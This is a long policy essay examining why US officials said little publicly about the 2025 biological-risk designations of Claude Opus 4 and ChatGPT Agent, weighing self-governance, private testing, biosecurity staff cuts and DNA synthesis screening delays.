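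In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward argues that Simmons is too strict about awareness. He changes the boardroom example so that one member daydreams through the chairman's announcement. Edward thinks the chairman could reasonably hold this member to the new date because the member was responsible for not paying attention. CAISI's job included watching for this kind of risk, so if its staff had overlooked the designations, they would have been responsible for missing them. However, the daydreamer missed a clear call for objections, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made no such call.

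Even if they had, it isn't clear what the government would have been consenting to. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act in an area where normally only the consenting party may act. American developers did not need a federal licence to release a model in 2025, and the Biden order had required reports rather than permission, so officials had no such right to give. At most they could approve of what the companies were doing, and Simmons distinguishes consent from an attitude of approval, which binds nobody.

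He also distinguished consenting from acts that only indicate that a person would consent if asked. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, an online summary of his 1976 paper, explains the distinction. The second description fits the administration well. Its orders and CAISI's mandate suggest that the administration would have agreed if Anthropic had asked in May 2025 to manage the biological risk by itself.

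### What Anthropic wanted from its thresholds

Anthropic did want governments to act, however. In its February 2026 post, it explained the "theory of change" behind the original policy. It had expected dangerous-capability thresholds, such as the ability to support the production of biological weapons from start to finish, to be important moments for the whole industry. When a model reached one, the company would apply its own safeguards and then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

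The claim that the voluntary system worked and no official needed to speak has a serious problem. Safeguards inside one company were only part of the policy's purpose. Anthropic also hoped that the thresholds would help build agreement about the risks and lead to requirements that it had no power to impose on its competitors. If a designation was supposed to start that process, the lack of any federal reaction to Claude Opus 4 was a disappointment by Anthropic's own standards.

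Anthropic judged that this part of the plan "did not play out in practice", although it saw some effect. It wrote that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" while policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It saw more progress in California, New York and the European Union, which had begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

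Anthropic put part of the blame on its own evidence. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic admitted that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

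If Anthropic found its evidence too weak to persuade others, as its admission suggests, officials had some excuse for leaving the matter to the company.

Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize Washington's inaction, because it cited the "anti-regulatory political climate" as part of its justification for weakening its own policy. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. It had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

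Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's main argument, that a developer which slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. They conclude that if only regulation can solve this problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for stronger rules than it has. They also describe a provision in the second version of the policy, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In May 2025 Anthropic was raising its safeguards, so the promise did not apply. In its retrospective, the company does not explain what, if anything, it asked federal officials to do about Claude Opus 4.

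So the retrospective weakens the claim that the system worked more than it weakens the claim that officials were content with it. Officials may be happy with an arrangement that disappoints the company that designed it, particularly if they never shared the company's aim.

### Voluntary evaluation as a policy

Defenders of the administration can reply that voluntary evaluation is itself a policy, and that officials stayed involved in the subject. Officials ended the mandatory reporting scheme they inherited, but they kept the federal testing institute when they could have closed it. They renamed it, gave it a mandate that included biosecurity, and recommended in the AI Action Plan that it lead tests of frontier models for national security risks.

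The administration also kept pre-deployment testing voluntary in its executive order of June 2026, by which time it had become much more worried about AI. Some of those involved had wanted to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order stated explicitly that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. CIO Dive called the order a "striking about-face", which fairly describes the government's interest in testing, but its opposition to compulsion had hardly changed.

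This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a rule as proof of indifference. It explains the silence less well, because the government could rely on voluntary testing and still comment publicly, as the two evaluations published in 2024 showed. Nothing in CAISI's new mandate, as SSTI summarised it, prevented the centre from publishing more evaluations in 2025.

If the administration was content with self-governance, it also had a good reason to say so. It had decided that mandatory safety reporting was a needless burden, and within six months two leading developers had adopted stricter safeguards without a mandate. This was a strong argument for deregulation, but the White House left it out of the Action Plan, and Kratsios did not mention it when a senator asked him about biosecurity in September.

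In October, the White House accused Anthropic of fearmongering. The accusation did not concern ASL-3, but officials who trusted Anthropic to judge the dangers of its own models probably would not have made it. Officials do seem to have preferred to leave companies alone, but this may have been a general preference that they held without any opinion on whether Anthropic and OpenAI had judged the biological risk correctly.

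## Second explanation: the matter was handled out of public view

Some federal employees were well placed to judge the biological risk. Government scientists tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, OpenAI briefed the administration, and dozens of government experts visited OpenAI's headquarters in the month that ChatGPT Agent came out. Officials may have learned about the risk through confidential channels, dealt with it there, and seen no reason to discuss it publicly.

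### What government testers saw of Claude Opus 4

The best evidence for this is a short passage near the end of the Claude Opus 4 system card, where Anthropic disclosed that the US AI Safety Institute, soon to become CAISI, tested the model before release together with the UK AI Security Institute. The two institutes independently assessed potential catastrophic risks from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the model's ability to act autonomously. Anthropic trained Opus 4 on web data up to March 2025, so the institutes can hardly have tested the finished model before that spring, when President Trump was already in office.

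The institutes were also to receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report, the internal document behind the designation. The system card mostly gives results for the final model, while the report compiles the scores of every version Anthropic tested during training. Anthropic also withholds some CBRN thresholds and results from the public because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with the partners who test its models before release. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to give AI safety institutes its confidential list of the CBRN capabilities that worried it most.

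Under the same policy, most Anthropic staff would see only a summary of a capabilities report, and a smaller group would see a minimally redacted version. If the policy was followed, the government's testers were therefore better informed than most of the company's employees. They may have been able to check things that outsiders could not, such as Anthropic's reasons for setting its acceptable limit for uplift at 2.8.

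Their findings may have influenced the designation. Anthropic listed third-party assessments among the evidence it gathered while deciding on the safety level. For chemical weapons, it ran no specific tests of its own and drew on analysis by the two institutes. If federal scientists helped Anthropic reach its decision, it would be a little odd to expect their agency to treat it as news.

But the passage on government testing is only a few sentences long. Anthropic did not report what the institutes found, whether they agreed with the designation, or whether the American or the British institute did the biological work. It also wrote that the institutes "will" receive the capabilities report, so their staff may not have read the full evidence until after the model went on sale.

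### The promise to notify the government

In the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the launch, Anthropic had also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity if a model requires stronger protections" than ASL-2. Opus 4 was the first model it released with stronger protections. It is unclear whether the promise applied, because the policy uses the word "requires" and Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 as a precaution.

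One can reasonably argue that it did not apply. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for Opus 4. Before the test results came in, it had already planned to use ASL-3. On this reading, Anthropic chose ASL-3 without the model requiring it. In the policy's footnote about uncertain cases, Anthropic wrote that it would "choose to implement" the safeguards, which gives this reading some support.

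The rest of the policy supports the opposite reading. In the policy's glossary, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 Standard as safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". By its own account, Anthropic could not certify Opus 4 this way. The system card's chapter on these tests opens with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard".

That line is compatible with the report on activating ASL-3 if "required" has two meanings. A model could require ASL-3 because it has the dangerous capability, or because, under Anthropic's policy, ASL-3 applies to any model the company cannot clear. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 met the first condition, but it knew that Opus 4 met the second. The promise to notify the government concerns the protections a model requires, which fits the second meaning better. A warning is also most useful to a government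 while the facts are still uncertain. The precautionary designation therefore probably triggered the promise, though Anthropic had left its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer to resolve unintended ambiguities in the policy.

Keeping the promise would have been easy. Anthropic set no deadline for the notice and did not specify its form or the recipient's rank. The AI Safety Institute, which had just tested the model, was surely a relevant entity, so an email telling its staff that Opus 4 would launch under ASL-3 would have been enough.

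Anthropic probably sent such a notice, but neither the company nor the government is known to have confirmed it publicly. The main text of the report on activating ASL-3 does not mention one. The log of policy updates on Anthropic's website has no entry about one either, but it has no entries at all between 14 May 2025 and February 2026, so it also omits the activation of ASL-3. Anthropic has used the log to admit small lapses, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late in 2024. It might have admitted a missed notice there too, so the lack of such an admission is evidence, though only weak evidence, that it sent one.

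When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the commitment to notify the US government. It promised instead to share recommendations with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats, once a model could significantly help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than those of past catastrophes.

Even a formal notice would not have called for any government action. Anthropic had promised to inform an agency, but not to wait for a reply or publish one. An official could have done everything expected of the government under the policy by reading the notice and filing it.

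### OpenAI's briefings and its biodefence summit

Before the designation, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability. ChatGPT Agent came out four weeks later. Officials who followed the company's announcements had time to prepare a response, in public or in private.

In the same post, OpenAI said it was working closely with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It also said it had worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US Energy Department nuclear weapons laboratory, to study the role of AI in wet labs, where people handle biological and chemical materials. Such work could help close the gap between written tests and real laboratories, but OpenAI did not say when it took place, which models it involved or what the results were.

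OpenAI then announced a biodefence summit for July, where a select group of government researchers and NGOs would discuss dual-use risks, which arise when the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. OpenAI also wanted to explore how its models could speed up their research, and to deepen its partnerships with the United States and allied governments.

The fullest account of what followed is a Washington Post article from August 2026, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. According to the article, OpenAI's researchers determined in the summer of 2025 that the company was close to High capability in biology. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration and hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters that July.

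The briefing is the only known contact in 2025 through which the administration's policymakers, and not just technical staff, may have learned of the biological threshold. The reporters did not name the officials, give a date or describe any reaction. They disclosed that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

The Post's reporters wrote that the summit's purpose was to discuss how OpenAI's systems could be used for biological defence. Soon after the event, Teran wrote in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that the participants explored biodefence applications, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. With so many specialists attending that month, it is hard to believe that nobody discussed the High threshold. But a meeting about how governments might use OpenAI's models is not a review of whether one of those models is safe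 to sell. Some of the experts may also have come from allied governments, and OpenAI had invited researchers, who seldom set national policy.

OpenAI had another, more technical channel. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, which OpenAI published in September 2025, says the company had partnered with CAISI for more than a year to evaluate its models' capabilities in areas including chemistry and biology. CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent. It may well have used this access to test the product's biological abilities, but OpenAI did not say that it had.

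The system card for ChatGPT Agent names two outside organisations that tested the product's biological capabilities, SecureBio and Signature Science, both of them private. Signature Science's experts tried to use the model to design new biological threats and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. The evidence that a federal body tested for biological risk is better for Claude Opus 4 than for ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic named the American institute and the subject of its testing, whereas for ChatGPT Agent a reader has to infer such testing from a general statement about OpenAI's models and a separate statement about early access.

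### Why officials might keep results private

Confidential testing already had a precedent. Since February 2024, Anthropic has had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, which Anthropic does not test itself, and the two use the results to develop safeguards together.

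Anthropic does not publish the test results. NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. The company therefore has to build safeguards against dangers the government describes to it only in outline, and the public learns that the tests exist but not how the models performed.

Officials could sensibly have treated biology in the same way. A detailed report on which steps a model handles well would help its developer fix the problem, but it would also show an attacker where to rely on the model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for keeping its own threat models private. Officials may also have worried about losing access, because CAISI depends on voluntary agreements and a company might share less if it expected the government to publish the results. These are good reasons, but no official appears to have given them for the silence about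 Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent.

However, they are stronger for nuclear weapons than for biology. Governments classify much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon, so NNSA can grade answers that Anthropic is not allowed to see. Much of the relevant biology is in scientific journals. OpenAI reported that SecureBio's virologists found that ChatGPT Agent gave more accurate citations than earlier models and led them to information in obscure publications. Private firms can write and grade biology tests, and both companies published many of the scores. NIST itself had published some biology results in 2024.

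The nuclear partnership also shows that an agency can keep test results secret without hiding that it ran the tests. Anthropic's system card describes the partnership. CAISI could likewise have confirmed in one sentence that it had tested Opus 4 for CBRN risks and given the company its findings, and this would not have helped an attacker. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't explain why officials never acknowledged the designation, though it can explain why the government published no scores.

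Defenders of the government might reply that the sentence was unnecessary because Anthropic had already told the public about the testing. The NIST notice of 25 September fits this reasoning, since it referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Officials who think this way may not have considered themselves silent. But their approach means the public has to learn what the government's testers did from the companies whose products they were testing.

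### Who tested, who knew and who decided

The companies' disclosures are weaker evidence that Washington handled the matter privately than they first appear. According to OpenAI, CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent that summer concerned computer security, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards.

OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its automated monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August. The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by retraining some of its monitors and correcting settings that had let harmful content through unchecked. OpenAI wrote that the institute thought the safeguards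 had become substantially stronger.

This is the best-documented example from 2025 of a government working quietly on the biological risk of a designated product, but the government was British. The American and British institutes were close partners, so CAISI may have left this part of the work to its counterpart and received the findings. Neither company described such an arrangement.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both benefit from appearing to have the government's confidence. OpenAI called its work with the two institutes "some of the deepest public-private collaborations" on testing real AI systems. The contacts probably did happen, since a federal agency could easily contradict a false claim about its work, and NIST instead confirmed that it was working with both companies. The companies' accounts are less reliable evidence of how seriously government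 officials took what they heard.

A larger problem is that handling a risk takes more than knowing about it. Someone with authority has to consider the evidence and make a decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. The joint tests of Opus 4 show that scientists in a Commerce Department agency knew what the model could do. They could advise Anthropic, but they had no power to stop a release or change federal policy. Their findings would have had to reach the centre's leadership, then the Commerce Secretary or the White House, before anyone could make such a decision, and there is no public evidence that they did.

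NNSA's partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI's evaluations with CAISI both began in 2024, under President Biden, so the testing did not need a decision from anyone in the new administration to continue. Staff could have carried on with it after January 2025 without a senior official asking about the results.

OpenAI's briefing may have reached people with more authority, but it would still show only what the company told them. A decision would normally have had some consequence, such as an order for CAISI to run further tests, a request that Anthropic change its safeguards, or a warning to developers that had no safeguards. No such step has come to light, though one could have been kept secret. The explanation is hard to disprove because any amount of public silence is compatible with secret action, so readers should be reluctant to accept it without positive evidence.

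The AI Action Plan is a possible but weak sign that the administration listened in private and responded through policy. In its June post, OpenAI called for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and the White House proposed the same thing in the plan five weeks later. But the White House did not need a confidential briefing about ChatGPT Agent to arrive at the idea, because OpenAI itself had presented it as building on a recent executive order, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had also recommended screening.

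Later statements are more informative, because by 2026 officials had a reason to defend their record. The White House official who defended it to the Washington Post cited the administration's policy work but did not mention a confidential review of the 2025 designations. Such a review would have been a better answer, and the official could have mentioned it without revealing any findings. In the same article, as The Philadelphia Inquirer printed it, an OpenAI spokesperson wrote that the administration had "increasingly prioritized this important issue as AI capabilities have expanded". OpenAI wants to keep working with the government and its wording is friendly, but it implies that the issue had been a lower priority before.

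Public references to CAISI's biological testing also became more specific. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.5, has a section on CAISI's evaluation of its biological capabilities. By then, the company could evidently disclose that a federal body had tested a particular model for this risk. CAISI may have done similar work on ChatGPT Agent and preferred to keep it quiet in 2025, or there may have been much less to disclose.

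A private warning also needs someone to receive it. Three former officials told the Post that at times after President Trump returned to office, nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

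## Third explanation: the risk was neglected under a policy that put opportunity first

If the White House at times had nobody working solely on biosecurity, officials may never have given the designations much thought, even in private. They may have chosen to pay little attention to AI's dangers because they cared more about its economic promise. Or staff cuts may have left nobody responsible for reading a company's report on biological risk and deciding whether to respond.

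The same administration set the policy and cut the staff, but deliberate neglect and understaffing would have had different effects. Officials who had chosen to ignore biological risk would have started little work on it, however many staff they had, while officials who wanted to act but lacked people would have started work and failed to finish it.

### Opportunity before safety

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's priorities in a speech to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He did not dismiss every safety concern, but he wanted governments to concentrate on opportunity. An official who took this speech as guidance three months later would have seen little reason to draw attention to Anthropic's warning.

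The administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May, hours before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

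The House offered no federal rule to replace the state rules that the ban would block. Supporters of the ban could argue, without ignoring the danger, that fifty sets of rules would burden developers and that biological weapons are a national problem. But a supporter who made that argument and took the designations seriously would have wanted a federal rule. President Trump had already revoked the federal reporting duty he inherited, so the states were the most likely source of any new legal duty to disclose a dangerous capability.

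The Washington Post's August 2026 article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, similarly reports that President Trump's team concentrated on removing barriers to AI development when he returned to office. It says the team's approach began to shift in spring 2026, when new models proved able to hack into computer networks. If that is right, two companies' warnings about biology the year before had not been enough to change the approach.

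### Who was left to answer

The Post based its account of the staff losses on four anonymous former officials, three of whom had worked for both President Biden and President Trump. Three of the four said the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term. All four said the team shrank rapidly after Trump returned. The White House relied instead on a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation Rand and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

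Former members of a team may exaggerate how much its loss matters, but other reporters documented much of the decline as it happened. The decline affected two separate units at different times.

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022, was already shrinking when President Trump took office. TIME reported in January 2025 that more than half of its 18 staff were leaving in the handover. They were on loan from other organisations, as Goodman explained in CNN's *Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, so their departure was not a cut in the usual sense. But the new administration did not replace them, and by March only one person remained. One of the office's former leaders wrote in Think Global Health that the last of the inherited staff had gone by the end of June. The office was therefore almost empty when Anthropic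 released Claude Opus 4, and empty when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July.

Gerald Parker, a veterinarian who had once commanded the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, headed the biosecurity directorate of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. (Several news outlets had wrongly reported that he was running the pandemic office.) Parker was in his post on 22 May, with a small team left over from the previous administration. The next day, Axios' *Trump, Rubio take aim at National Security Council's "Deep State"* (2025) quoted a White House official as saying "We're gutting the Deep State", and reported that the White House would cut the council's staff of 350 to about half.

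Parker left in July, apparently a few days after ChatGPT Agent came out on the 17th. Katherine Eban broke the story on 30 July in STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025). Her LinkedIn post, reproduced by the blogger hogvet51 in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, said he had departed "last week", which would have been about when the White House published the AI Action Plan. Her article said only that he had resigned "in recent weeks", so he may have given notice before ChatGPT Agent's release.

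Eban reported that Parker spent months trying to build up the directorate, but the White House stymied him. By the end he had no dedicated administrative staff, and he left behind one part-time employee. In August The Atlantic called the unit defunct, in a passage that appears in KFF Health News' *No One Is Left To Protect The US From Biothreats* (2025).

These dates show that Parker, the government's senior biosecurity official, was in office when Anthropic announced its designation and very probably when OpenAI announced its own. That rules out the simplest version of the staffing argument, that nobody was there to answer. Parker had the background to judge both claims, though it is not known whether he read them, but he lacked the staff to act on them. The staffing shortage explains the silence in the autumn better than the silence in the first days after either release, because by autumn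 the White House had no senior biosecurity official to ask for a second look.

Even a full biosecurity staff might not have ended the silence, because they would have advised the officials who spoke publicly about AI rather than addressed the public themselves. Those officials worked mainly at OSTP and the Commerce Department, and they were active all year. Still, a spokesperson with no biologist to consult had a good reason not to comment on whether a novice could make a biological weapon.

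The White House called the claim of lost expertise "fake news". It told STAT that it had moved the biosecurity portfolio to the Homeland Security Council, which shares a staff with the National Security Council. Several officials replied that the directorate was not functioning, wherever it was housed.

The White House had a reasonable case for reorganising. *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, an Atlantic Council commentary on the Post's findings, pointed out that presidents have arranged this work differently since at least the 1918 influenza pandemic, and argued that keeping the pandemic office separate had divided related work. Raj Panjabi, who ran biodefence at the National Security Council under President Biden, told Goodman he thought it was good to have one person in one office. But the Atlantic Council found that the cuts had left the White House with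 fewer officials to deal with biological events, and urged it to hire more.

The move also made the silence harder to investigate. Goodman reported that the public could request the pandemic office's records, but that the law on presidential records protects National Security Council records from disclosure. If Parker wrote a memo about Claude Opus 4, outsiders are unlikely to see it soon.

Agencies outside the White House also lost expertise. Two of the Post's sources said that reorganisations had broken up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological threats. The White House began to rebuild its own staff in July 2026. It put one health official in charge of the otherwise empty pandemic office and appointed a second specialist to the National Security Council, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is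 Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. A spokesperson said that the new head of the pandemic office was there to help with several ongoing outbreaks, and did not mention AI.

### Why orders for synthetic DNA matter

The government's silence is weak evidence of neglect, because officials who were content to let Anthropic and OpenAI manage the risk would have been just as quiet. A better test is whether the government did the work that only it could do. An AI company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't control who sells DNA.

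Biologists routinely buy DNA and RNA, known together as nucleic acids, from suppliers that make the sequence they request and post it to them. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Some laboratories now make DNA themselves with machines called benchtop synthesisers, so a screening system also has to cover which sequences those machines are allowed to make.

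A chatbot can explain a procedure and correct a novice's mistakes in private, but it cannot supply the materials. Ordering them is one of the few steps that someone else can see. Checking orders also matters more as models improve. Someone who bought a dangerous sequence used to need years of training to use it, and in 2025 the companies worried that their products might make up for some of that training.

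President Biden's White House made this connection in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which called screening "an effective, targeted measure" against misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues list AI's help with biological knowledge and the falling cost of DNA synthesis among the developments that lower barriers to misuse. They want the government to make screening compulsory.

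Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 suggested that this barrier still worked, at least where suppliers had it in place, since no model completed the exercise on getting past screening. But screening has to be kept up to date. According to the Post, Microsoft researchers in October 2025 described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing systems missed, and then patching the gaps.

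### The order of May 2025 and its missed deadline

President Trump had ordered stronger screening before either company made its announcement. On 5 May 2025, seventeen days before the release of Claude Opus 4, he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Most of the order concerns gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible), but it also required OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, by 3 August, so that screening would be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable".

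The order also set a 180-day deadline that was more relevant to the designations. By 1 November, OSTP was to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal money, including ways to achieve screening there. If officials lacked the legal power to carry it out, they were to draft legislation for the president. The 2024 framework covered only buyers with federal research funding, so this strategy could have closed the gap that mattered most for the novices Anthropic and OpenAI had in mind.

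In *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise*, published the same week, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomed the order's screening provisions but feared that other parts would damage valuable research. An administration that had decided to ignore biological risk would hardly have set these deadlines. Yet President Trump did not mention AI in the order. He presented the danger mainly as coming from reckless laboratories and foreign research, and the White House did not link screening to AI until it published the Action Plan in July.

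In June the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), which suggested how to assess screening and keep its standards up to date. But the August deadline passed without a new policy, shortly after Parker left. President Trump had told OSTP to coordinate the revision with his national security adviser, whose biosecurity directorate now had one part-time employee.

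Almost a year later, NOTUS reported that OSTP had not released any of the guidelines due under the order. A former official told the outlet that this was because "the people who work these issues at NSC and OSTP keep turning over". The administration issued its gain-of-function policy that summer, but the Post found in August 2026 that the screening policy had still not been issued.

The 2024 framework made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screened their orders. On the web page for ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services said that agencies would revise or replace the framework, and promised to update the page once the new version was available. Suppliers therefore had a reason to wait for that version before spending money on compliance.

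Staff turnover explains this delay more convincingly than the preference for deregulation does, though the evidence for it comes mainly from former officials. Hopkins (2026), who had welcomed the Action Plan's screening proposals, describes unusually broad support for such rules in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Supporters included national security advocates in both parties and an industry that wanted federal law to require screening, so officials who wanted to avoid burdening business had little reason to delay.

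### What the White House issued in November 2026

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up a sequence. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions.

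The government can enforce these rules. A researcher who breaks them can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, more than two years after ChatGPT Agent came out.

Specialists called the rules progress, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*, gives three of their views. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary practice to verified compliance. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the rules would make misuse harder but worried that the 50-nucleotide minimum still leaves room for split orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use.

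The bigger limitation is that the rules still do not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals, a gap the 180-day strategy was supposed to close. The White House wrote that agencies should apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, while those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to accept the cost. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market and cites two bipartisan bills as a starting point.

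This slightly weakens the charge of neglect. A similar policy issued by OSTP's August 2025 deadline would have done less about the threat the companies described than the fifteen-month delay suggests, because a privately funded novice could still have looked for a supplier that did not screen. The missed deadline is better evidence of how the administration worked than of the loss of a safeguard that would have stopped such a person.

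### Biodefence budgets

The Post cited two budget analyses by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington. In the first, the council found that biodefence spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in President Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. In the second, on the most recent budget request, it concluded that the administration's funding proposals did not match what it said about biosecurity. The council also complained that cuts and reorganisations were "clouding budgetary transparency", so outsiders may struggle to tell exactly how much the government is spending.

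The slight decline in biodefence funding falls far short of abandonment. The proposed cuts are stronger evidence, because a budget request shows what a president would do if Congress agreed. They suggest, without relying on anonymous former officials, that biodefence was a low priority. But biodefence money also pays for work such as vaccines and disease surveillance, which a government might cut or protect for reasons unconnected with AI, so the totals cannot show whether anyone weighed the two companies' warnings.

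### The administration's reply

A White House official wrote to the Post in August 2026 that the administration had been developing policy "for over a year", and cited the AI Action Plan. The official also called President Biden's screening policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of staff who had worked on it.

The administration's criticism of the earlier policy holds up well. *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a White House fact sheet that accompanied the May 2025 order, already listed the 2024 framework among "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting". The November 2026 policy corrects this weakness by having NIST test the screening software and the suppliers.

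The claim about more than a year of work is also accurate, but it is a weaker defence because President Trump had allowed only 90 days. Each month of delay left the country relying on a framework that the White House itself considered inadequate. The official did not address the Post's questions about staffing, the most likely reason for the delay.

The order, the consultation and the eventual policy make it hard to believe that officials had decided to ignore biological risk. They are much weaker evidence of how officials treated the designations. President Trump signed the order before either company made its announcement, and officials could have done all of this work without asking whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent made it more urgent. A president's team that put AI opportunity first and had few biologists to consult could easily have treated synthetic DNA and chatbots as separate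 subjects.

The shortage of people and money may also affect the new policy. NIST has to write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warned that the agency had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

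## Fourth explanation: officials saw nothing that called for a reply

Officials may have known about both designations and seen no need to respond. Unlike being content with self-government, this requires no opinion about who should govern AI. A busy official could have thought that two companies had taken a sensible precaution with their own products and that no harm had followed. A more sceptical one could have doubted the danger or suspected the companies of exaggerating it.

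### A private label on a private product

Neither ASL-3 nor High capability has any legal meaning, and each company can change its own scale. A federal comment on one of these labels would have given it some official standing. Officials might then have had to comment on the next one, or explain why a rival's model had no label. Even in 2024, NIST published joint evaluations of only two new models, so silence was the usual federal response to a launch.

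Anthropic does not seem to have complained. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), posted on 5 September, the company recalled its decision to use ASL-3, praised the biosecurity measures in the AI Action Plan and said it had "benefited immensely" from voluntary testing with CAISI and its British counterpart. A company that wants to keep working with the government has good reason to be polite, but Anthropic could have asked for a public assessment of its claim and did not.

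The warning was not entirely new to the White House either. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* reports that Anthropic wrote to OSTP in March 2025 urging action on AI security, after its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed alarming improvements in helping with parts of bioweapons development. Officials who had read that letter may have seen the May announcement as more of the same. But the situation had worsened in those two months, because Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model had reached the threshold.

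The designations were precautionary, but they gave officials more reason to comment than the Transportation Department has when a carmaker fits stronger brakes. Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that a customer might use their products to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons, and governments regard protecting the public from such weapons as their job. One of President Trump's senior advisers said as much that summer.

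### What Kratsios said about biological risk

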